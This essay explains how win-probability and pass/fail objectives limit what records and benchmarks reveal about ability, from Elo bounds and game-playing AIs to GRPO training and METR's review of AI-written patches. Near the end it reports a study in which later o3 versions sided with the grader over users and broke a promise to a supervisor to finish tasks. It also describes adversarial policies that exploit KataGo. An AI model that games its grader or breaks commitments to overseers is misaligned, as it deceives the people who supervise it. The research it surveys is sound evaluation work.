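Under the Elo system, every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so the odds are 10 to 1 at 400 points, 100 to 1 at 800 and 1,000 to 1 at 1,200. A player who wins a share *p* of the games therefore leads by 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points. A draw counts as half a win, so two chess engines that draw almost every game against each other get almost the same rating, however good they both are.

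If a player has won 60 games out of 60, the observed winning rate is 1, and the formula gives an infinite lead. A better question is how weak the player could be and still have a reasonable chance of such a record. If the player wins each game independently with probability *p*, the chance of 60 straight wins is *p*^60. This is 5% when *p* is 0.05^(1/60), or about 95.1%, which corresponds to a lead of about 516 points. A weaker player would win all 60 games less than one time in 20, so 95.1% is the 95% lower bound on the winning rate.

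| Straight wins | Lower bound on winning rate | Lower bound on rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.4% | −216 |
| 10 | 74.1% | 183 |
| 20 | 86.1% | 317 |
| 60 | 95.1% | 516 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1,009 |

The bound rises slowly. Once the run is fairly long, twice as many wins add only about 120 points.

An undefeated record puts no upper bound on a player's strength, because a stronger player is always more likely to go undefeated. A player with an 800-point lead would win 60 games in a row 55% of the time. With a lead of 1,200 points the chance is 94%, and with 1,600 it is 99.4%. The last two players would usually have the same record, although one loses ten times as often as the other.

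### How much less a result tells than a margin

Recording the margin of each game would help the evaluator estimate strength. To calculate how much, suppose margins follow a bell curve with average μ and known spread σ, and the evaluator wants to estimate *x* = μ/σ, the average margin in units of spread.

1. A single margin, divided by σ, equals *x* plus a random error with a variance of 1.
2. A single result is 1 for a win, with probability Φ(*x*), and 0 for a loss. Its variance is Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*)).
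3. A small increase in *x* raises the chance of winning by φ(*x*) times that increase, where φ is the height of the bell curve. Converting an error in the winning rate into an error in *x* therefore means dividing by φ(*x*), and the variance becomes Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))/φ(*x*)².
4. Information is the inverse of variance. The information in a result, as a share of the information in a margin, is therefore φ(*x*)²/[Φ(*x*)(1 − Φ(*x*))].

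| Average margin in units of spread | Chance of winning | Information in a result, compared with a margin | Results needed to match one margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

Between equal players, keeping only the name of the winner loses about a third of the information. When one player nearly always wins, it loses almost all of it. (The comparison holds for long records. In a short one the stronger player may not lose at all, and the results then give no finite estimate.)

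The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows the spread. Wins and losses depend only on the ratio μ/σ, so no number of them could distinguish an average margin of 3 with a spread of 1 from an average of 30 with a spread of 10, but a handful of margins would be enough to tell the two apart.

But a margin is informative about ability only if the agent was trying to enlarge it. The *SAI* network won by an average of 7.5 points when it played only to win. An evaluator who recorded the margins of 400 such games could not have known from them that the network could average 31.2 by playing for points. For an agent with a win-probability objective, recording margins therefore recovers much less information about ability than the table suggests.

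### AlphaGo's 60 wins and AlphaGo Zero's 100

AlphaGo Master is DeepMind's later name for the version of AlphaGo that won 60 online games around New Year 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that Master used the same learning algorithm as its successor, AlphaGo Zero, whose reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The 516-point bound applies to Master's typical opponent under the conditions of those games. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes Hassabis calling them "unofficial online games at fast time controls". The results don't show how the same professionals would have done with hours to think, or how far above 516 points the real gap was.

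AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. After the full three days, it played that version 100 times and won every game, under the time limits of Lee's match and with 4 of Google's specialized chips against the older program's 48. This result implies a lead of at least 607 Elo points.

Zero's match against Master was more informative because Zero lost some games. DeepMind trained a larger version of Zero for 40 days, and it won 89 games to 11. That score corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, with a 95% interval from about 250 to 490. The two perfect records, with 160 wins between them, could not provide an upper bound.

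Silver and colleagues also rated the programs in a tournament at five seconds per move. Zero was rated 5,185, Master 4,858 and the version that beat Lee 3,739. The 327-point gap between Zero and Master agrees well with the 89–11 match. The 1,119-point gap between Master and the Lee version is much harder to check, because it implies one loss in about 630 games and no other program with a published rating falls between the two. That estimate must depend on very few upsets or on the assumptions of the rating method.

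In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history". Its results support that ranking, but they show much less clearly how far ahead of human players it was.

### OpenAI Five's public matches

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play it. The system's reward was only partly a win-probability objective. A win was worth 5, and the system also earned 6 for destroying a barracks, between 2.25 and 4.5 for a tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 when a hero died. Whatever one side gained was subtracted from the other's reward.

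OpenAI added these rewards because they sped up learning. In a small trial with only a win/loss reward, the agent still learned to beat a scripted program consistently but needed far more games.

All the rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes. Forty minutes into a game, destroying a barracks was worth about 0.8, compared with 5 for winning. OpenAI Five therefore had more incentive than AlphaGo to build a large lead, at least early in the game, and its lead in gold or buildings is probably a better guide to its ability than AlphaGo's lead in points. It is still an imperfect measure, because winning ends the game and any chance to collect more rewards.

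In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. The table of straight wins shows that two games prove little, since a team 216 points weaker than OG would have won both 5% of the time.

The public matches that followed are much better evidence. Over four days Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. Its winning rate of 99.4% corresponds to about 894 points. But OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that people quit before play had begun. Without them the rate is 99.0%, or 795 points. The fairest figure is probably between the two, since most people who quit were losing but a few had technical or personal reasons.

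Both figures are averages over opponents of very different strength. All 42 losses were to just 29 teams, fewer than 1% of the total. OpenAI had opened the system to the public partly to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. The totals don't show whether it could, because those 29 teams may have found a weakness or may just have been very good. The games also allowed only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes.

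After the matches, OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the training environment. Rerun took about a fifth of the computation used for Five and won over 98% of its games against the version of Five that had beaten OG. OpenAI stopped training it while it was still improving. Rerun's record shows that a system could be much stronger than one that had beaten the world champions, though it doesn't show that Five itself had hidden ability.

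To avoid lopsided games, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI mostly tested each new version of their system against older ones that it would beat between 15% and 85% of the time. Under the Elo formula, the information in one result is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of winning, so a game against an opponent that a system beats 99% of the time provides only 4% as much information as a game against an equal.

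### AlphaStar on the ladder

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar's main reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It sometimes received extra rewards for following strategies from human games, and it was penalized for moving too far from human play.

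An early version won all ten of its games against two professionals in December 2018. It had faster controls than the later version and could see more of the map at once. A prototype with a more human view of the map then lost a game to one of those players.

For the final test, DeepMind entered AlphaStar anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players by rating. This is a better design than a series of one-sided matches because a player who keeps winning meets stronger opponents until they start to lose. AlphaStar played 30 games with each of the game's three races (factions with different units). Its ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players.

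These ratings have both an upper and a lower limit, but 30 games don't determine them very precisely. The rating model gives a player rated *r* a chance of Φ((*r* − *s*)/568) of beating an opponent rated *s*. Even if every opponent had been exactly as strong as AlphaStar, the typical error after 30 games would be about 130 points. The difference between Protoss and Zerg is probably real, but the smaller differences between each of them and Terran could be luck.

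An earlier test, run partway through training, gave only a lower bound on AlphaStar's rating. DeepMind stopped it while the rating was still rising, because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous. Anonymity also limited the final test. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it did not directly measure whether opponents could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

### Tests that models have used up

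A test with a fixed set of questions works like an opponent who never improves. One example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest section of that mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the research group Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI reported 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

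The last two scores come from a revised set of problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, its Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of which are public and do not count towards the main score, so Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. If the 41 are a fair sample of problems of this kind, a 90% interval for Astra's failure rate runs from about one in 800 to one in nine, and the lower end would be zero if Astra had answered all 41 correctly.

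OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the tier's original 48 problems and their solutions. That access doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had kept back.

Tier 4 is now nearly useless for comparing the strongest models, though it worked well while their scores were between about 15% and 85%. A model that could solve much harder problems than Astra can would get at most one more answer right, because the test has no harder questions. The agent's objective doesn't cause this, since a model gains nothing by holding back on a problem with one right answer.

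New questions can restore some of the information. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws found between June and August 2026, partly because the models might have seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%. Both models had room to improve, and the gap between them was larger than the original test could have shown.

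Whether a test can still measure improvement can also depend on how the evaluator runs it. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when OpenAI's software connected it to the test. It scored 62.7% with the standard software (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

### When the grader is weaker than the model

Evaluators can write harder mathematics problems as long as someone can check the answers. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* is about fields where the only standard is what human experts think.

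Manheim imagines people in 1970 deciding to measure chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, because a program that played more like a grandmaster was better. It would have started to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, their grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster might not be able to tell just from playing an engine whether it was slightly or vastly superhuman. Chess avoided this problem because engines can play one another, but two systems that diagnose cancer, for example, can't compete in this way.

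The scores can even rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose experts label a set of scans as cancer or no cancer, and 5% of their labels are wrong. A model that is right about every scan agrees with the labels 95% of the time, while a model that reproduces the experts' judgments, mistakes included, agrees 100% of the time. If the first model detects a tumor that no human can see, the test counts this as an error.

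Manheim accepts that the answer sometimes becomes clear with time. A patient may develop a cancer that doctors can detect a year later, provided somebody goes back and checks. Treatment advice is harder to judge, because doctors would reject advice that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it would have worked. Accident rates are an objective measure of self-driving cars, but the cars have to obey the speed limit, so one that could drive safely at twice that speed would look much like one that could not.

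The argument is persuasive where experts' opinions are the only evidence, but weaker where an answer is easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof. Manheim expects people to notice superhuman ability in such cases.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An impressive record can also make a system look stronger than it is. The 95% lower bound assumes that future opponents will resemble past ones, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the system will not.

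*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. An early version of KataGo had already beaten ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers started with an untrained network and trained it only in games against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it started to win. When the attacking program searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves.

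The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The second adversary won 95.7% of its games at that setting and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

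The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they assume that players can be ranked in a single order. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 95.7% score against KataGo puts it about 540 points higher, so no human should have a chance against it. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

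KataGo's earlier victories are still evidence that it can beat strong players who play normally, but no number of such wins would have shown whether it could beat an opponent who doesn't.

When DeepMind trained AlphaStar, it prepared for this problem by also training exploiters, agents meant to find strategies that beat the main agents. Some agents formed cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. This suggests that the main agents had become hard to exploit, at least by the strategies the exploiters had found.

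KataGo's developer also tried training against the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games. The developer then added examples from that adversary to KataGo's training, but a new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Both adversaries used a variant of the ring attack. The training had made KataGo harder to beat, since the original adversary had won far more often, but KataGo still lost most of its games to these adversaries even though no human could beat it in normal play.

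## Pass/fail rewards in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's answer with the known solution or, for code, runs a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This is a win-probability objective, so two programs that pass the same tests both get a reward of 1, even if one runs ten times faster.

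A Go program that is ahead may play only well enough to win. A language model trained with pass/fail rewards will not necessarily likewise do only enough to pass, because its behavior depends on how the reward changes it.

### Comparing each attempt with its group

The most common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at each problem, usually 8 or 16. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in future, depending on its advantage:

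*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose six of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433, or about +0.58, and each failure gets −0.75/0.433, or about −1.73. A fast program and a slow program that both pass get the same +0.58.

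If all eight attempts pass, the average is 1 and every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from this group, even if one program is far better than the rest.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how strongly a group changes the model. If *k* of *G* attempts pass, the size of the change is proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, which is also the group's standard deviation. For a group of eight:

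| Passes | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure | Strength of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The model can still change when the advantage is zero. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a second term, which penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. But that term does not indicate which of the passing answers is better.

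### The strongest signal is at 50%

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four measures of how much a model can learn from a group of attempts, and all four peak when half the attempts pass. One measure is the number of ways to pair a pass with a failure. A group of eight attempts has 16 such pairs if four pass, 7 if seven pass and none if all eight pass. Another measure is the chance that a group contains both passes and failures. For a group of eight, that chance is 99% if the model passes half the time, 34% if it passes 95% of the time and 8% if it passes 99% of the time. Evaluators learn most from games between equally strong players for much the same reason.

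Many problems are far from that midpoint. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had tried 64 times. They calculated that with groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would produce a unanimous group and so no signal. Groups of 64 would cut this to 17%, but the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never, so larger groups would probably help little with those. In a simulated training run, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the problems.

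*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports the same trend in the advantages. As accuracy rises, most advantages collect near zero, while the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative ones. The training reward then levels off. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that this happens because the reward no longer provides a signal, and that it is easy to mistake for the model having learned all it can.

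Zhu and colleagues tried to keep each group's pass rate near 50% by changing where attempts start. If most attempts at a problem fail, the model continues from the opening steps of a successful attempt, and if most pass, it continues from those of a failed one. On software engineering tasks, this method reached about the same best score as ordinary training, 2.01 times as fast for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter one. In a smaller test on mathematics, changing the starting point only for mostly failing groups made training 1.13 times as fast, and changing it for mostly passing groups as well raised this to 1.92.

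Starting the model from a bad position makes it fail where it almost never did before, just as handicap stones make a strong Go player lose more often. This helps the model learn to pass from worse positions, but every pass still earns the same reward, regardless of quality.

### A fixed reference

Another solution is to stop comparing attempts with their own group. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, set the advantage to 2*r* − 1, so that every pass gets +1 and every failure gets −1, whatever the other attempts did. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and compared this rule with a standard group-based one:

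| Attempts per group | Accuracy, group average | Accuracy, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With groups of four, training with the standard rule barely improved on the untrained model's score of 25.5%. In one logged run, 69% of those groups were unanimous, meaning that every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Most of the difference disappears with groups of eight, as expected if unanimous groups were the cause.

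The fixed reference restores a signal for unanimous groups, but the signal still only distinguishes passes from failures. In the logged run, nearly four fifths of these groups were all failures, and the rule makes the model less likely to repeat those attempts. When all the attempts pass, each gets +1, whether the program is fast or slow. On average, training therefore favors passing more often but doesn't favor one way of passing over another.

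### Credit for passing some of the tests

Programming problems usually come with many tests, so a developer can reward a model for the share of tests its program passes instead of only for passing all of them. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards on three models, with 16 attempts per problem and all other settings the same.

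In the main experiment, the model trained with partial credit learned faster at first, but the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward caught up. At the end, a single attempt passed every test 40.9% of the time with partial credit and 40.6% without it. At least one of 16 attempts passed slightly less often with partial credit, at 55.6% against 57.6%. The two trained models either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems. On another model, Qwen3-4B, partial credit did worse on single attempts too, at 44.2% against 46.4%. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing during training.

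The partial-credit reward did produce more varied scores, and nearly half of the attempts in groups with any variation scored between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues think the problem is that the share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A crude shortcut can pass most tests, and one small bug can make an otherwise sound program fail most of them. Training then encourages some changes that lead away from a full solution, and changes based on different attempts can cancel out.

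Partial credit may also have made the distinction between failure and success less clear, as the score target may have done for the Go program Leela Zero Score. With ten tests, going from nine passes to ten adds 0.1 to the reward, the same as going from three to four.

Partial credit measures how far an attempt falls below the pass mark. Programs that pass every test still all score 1, so in a group of only such programs every advantage is zero. The study therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if developers also rewarded passing programs for speed or clarity.

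### Qualities that the reward ignores

Qualities that earn no reward can still change during training if they are associated with passing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking. For any fixed property of an answer, such as its length, the change in its average level over one training step is

Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*)

where *s* is how much of the property an answer has and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the property tend to become more likely. Biologists use the same equation to describe how natural selection changes a trait.

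Soubki and colleagues trained a small model to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompt included a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test.

The speed of a program could change in the same way. Suppose half of a model's programs are simple and slow and pass 90% of the time, while the other half are optimized and pass 70% of the time because optimization introduces bugs. The overall pass rate is 80%, and in a large group the simple programs have an average advantage of +0.25 and the optimized ones −0.25. Training will shift the model towards slow programs, although the reward doesn't measure speed. This is like giving up points in Go to make a win safer. If fast programs passed more often, for example because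 the tests had a strict time limit, training would favor them instead.

### Rewarding short answers

Language models often reason at length before answering, and every token costs money. Developers can therefore use a length penalty, which gives correct answers a higher reward when they are shorter. Passing answers then no longer all earn the same reward, but the difference favors those that took less work.

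Suppose an incorrect answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1 minus 0.02 for every 1,000 tokens. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens then earns 0.96 and one of 8,000 tokens earns 0.84. In a group of eight with two failures, three short passes and three long ones, the advantages are:

| Answer | Advantage with two failures in the group | Advantage when all eight pass |
|---|---|---|
| Short pass | +0.72 | +1.00 |
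| Long pass | +0.42 | −1.00 |
| Failure | −1.72 | – |

(The last column assumes four short passes and four long ones.) Training still encourages the long correct answers when some attempts fail, but when all eight pass, it discourages them as strongly as it encourages the short ones. Making the penalty ten times smaller would not change the last column, because dividing by σ scales the remaining differences back up. In variants of GRPO that skip this division, a small penalty has only a small effect.

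*GDEPO* (2026) proves that when a reward combines correctness with other components, a correct answer can get a negative advantage even in a group that includes failures.

A length penalty therefore reduces effort most on problems the model already solves reliably. If the extra tokens were repetition, nothing is lost. If the model was using them to make its code faster or to check cases that the tests don't cover, training discourages that work, and the pass rate won't reflect the loss. The objective then penalizes work beyond the pass mark instead of merely not rewarding it. There are other ways to limit long reasoning. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, the developers of Kimi 1.5 increased the length of its reasoning in stages during training, partly to reduce overthinking.

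### Training and searching for the best score

Some systems are designed to find the best result they can. They usually keep a pass mark and grade everything above it. In the mathematical and programming tasks in *CURIO* (2026), for example, an invalid answer earns 0 and a valid one earns a reward calculated from its score.

*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) distinguishes two ways of judging *k* attempts together. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one attempt passes. Max@*k* is the average of the best score among the attempts, so unlike pass@*k*, it can increase when an attempt that already passes gets a higher score.

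Aiming for the best score also changes how much risk is worth taking. Suppose one approach always scores 1, and another scores 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, but in 64 attempts the second has a 99.9% chance of producing at least one 5, and the failures don't matter if the developer keeps only the best result. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several findings that models trained on the average score of single attempts do less well when only the best of several attempts counts. *MaxCode* (2026), a method for making code faster, guides its search partly by the best result so far, much as McMillen and Veloso had their soccer team take the score into account.

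Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, combined training and search in a system called TTT-Discover. It takes an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and trains it on a single problem, with 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, at a cost of about $500. The quantity it maximizes is a version of

(1/β) log E[*e*^(β*R*)]

where *R* is the score of an attempt. When β is close to zero, this is the average score. As β grows, high scores count for more and the value approaches the maximum. The system adjusts β as it goes.

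One task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The score was the inverse of the running time, and an incorrect kernel scored 0. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on one type of processor, against 1,371 for the best human entry in an earlier competition. On an older type it took 2,198 microseconds, against 4,531.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran simpler versions with the same number of attempts. The table gives the running time of the best kernel each one found, in microseconds:

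| Training during the search | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| For the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| For the best score | 5,274 | 1,203 |

A test that checked only correctness would have passed all six kernels, although the slowest took more than four times as long as the fastest. Training for the best score made a large difference only when the model could also build on its earlier solutions. These results come from single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say more tuning might have improved the simpler versions.

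The top row is the best evidence of hidden ability, because the same model, with unchanged weights, wrote a kernel 2.6 times as fast when it could improve on its earlier work. The bottom row includes new training, so it shows what developers could make from the model for a few hundred dollars, much as Leela's developers retrained chess networks for odds games.

TTT-Discover improved the best known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, which asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal sets so that no single difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. People had brought the bound down to 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches with a language model without retraining it, had reached 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve had also been searching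 for the best score, so even the result of such a search is only a lower bound on what a system could find. TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve on another mathematical problem and did not beat the best human kernels in a second competition.

None of the versions in the table used a pass/fail reward, and TTT-Discover can't currently use one because it needs a score that varies. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes that the rule for choosing β has a solution only if the rewards in a group differ. A group of equally good answers would therefore cause the same problem as in GRPO, but ties are much rarer when the reward is a running time.

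### How far the analogy with Go holds

AlphaGo chooses each move by searching for the best chance of winning, regardless of how many points it would win by. A language model doesn't normally run a search like this when it writes a program. It writes the kind of program that its training has made likely, and the pass/fail reward had its effect during that training.

Once every attempt passes, a pass/fail reward stops changing the model, but it doesn't erase what the model has already learned. A model that learned from careful programmers' code may keep writing fast, clear programs even though they earn no extra reward, while another may keep writing slow ones. An evaluator who knows that a Go program maximizes its probability of winning can predict that it will have little reason to gain more points when far ahead. But an evaluator who knows only that developers trained a language model on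 pass/fail rewards can't predict how good its passing answers will be, or how much better they could have been.

The analogy would be much closer if models learned to aim at whatever their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. This aim is hard to detect by ordinary observation because, whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same way as one that aims to help the user.

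They separated the two as follows:

1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents which stated that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in Python and that users prefer another.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model gives the grader more weight than the user. Højmark and colleagues also tested other style choices and replaced the users with the developer's leadership or an invented European law.

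They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other parties changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a more serious test, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed it to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

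The style results are relevant to work above the pass mark because a program can pass its tests in either style. They suggest that a late version's choice between two equally correct programs depends partly on what it believes the grader wants. If such a model believed that the grader only ran the tests, then while it worked it would have a reason to pass them but no further reason to make the program fast, just as AlphaGo has no reason during a game to win by a larger margin.

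That last step is an inference, because Højmark and colleagues changed beliefs about style and honesty and did not measure how hard the models tried once they could pass. Their evidence comes mainly from coding tasks, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some of them, including the set closest to ordinary programming work. They also tested versions of o3 other than the one OpenAI released. *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely in a simple mathematical model. The tendency may therefore be stronger in real models with broader training, but this is a hypothesis.

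The same method could test the analogy. One copy of a model would learn that graders time every program, and the other that they check only whether it passes. If both copies passed equally often but the first wrote faster programs, the second could have written faster programs than it did.

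## Deployed models above the pass mark

The maintainers of a shared software project usually review a proposed change before they merge it into the project. They can reject a change that passes every test, so their decisions provide evidence about the quality of passing work. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, collected such decisions in a study published in March 2026.

METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects, who reviewed 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch. The grader had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether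 the grader rejected good work, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 problems.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automatic grader.

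This doesn't measure how far models are behind human programmers. The human patches had usually gone through rounds of comments and revision, while the models had one attempt. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed these failures. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and only these are evidence about quality above the pass mark. Of the study's 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 passed 60, GPT-5 passed 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

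METR had tried a smaller comparison in August 2025, described in its *Research Update*. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the original programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed all of the human-written tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches and found none ready to merge. The table shows the share of patches with each problem.

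| Problem | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written | 100% | 91% |
| Poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken. This estimate is rough because it is based on only four patches. Problems outside the main function were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, so passing the tests was little evidence of the quality of the rest of the work.

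### Just enough, or no better

The models may have written code that was just good enough to pass, or they may have been unable to write anything better. METR doesn't claim its March results show a limit of capability. It thinks better prompting and other elicitation could probably fix many of the problems, and it points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

The agent in the August study could not see the tests, so it couldn't work up to a known pass mark and stop there, as AlphaGo can when it estimates that a narrow lead is safe. But it could have learned to do just enough. If its training rewarded programs only for passing tests, documentation never affected the reward, so training did not encourage the model to write it unprompted. METR raises the related possibility that training on automatic scores makes models better at work that a program can grade than at work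 it can't.

Poor quality can also come from doing too much. In one of METR's examples, the task was to write a function that cuts text while treating each emoji as one character. The agent's code is nearly twice as long as the human's. It checks the type of every argument, and it checks whether a count is zero immediately after adding one to a number that can't be negative, so that check can never succeed. An agent trying to do as little as possible would have left it out.

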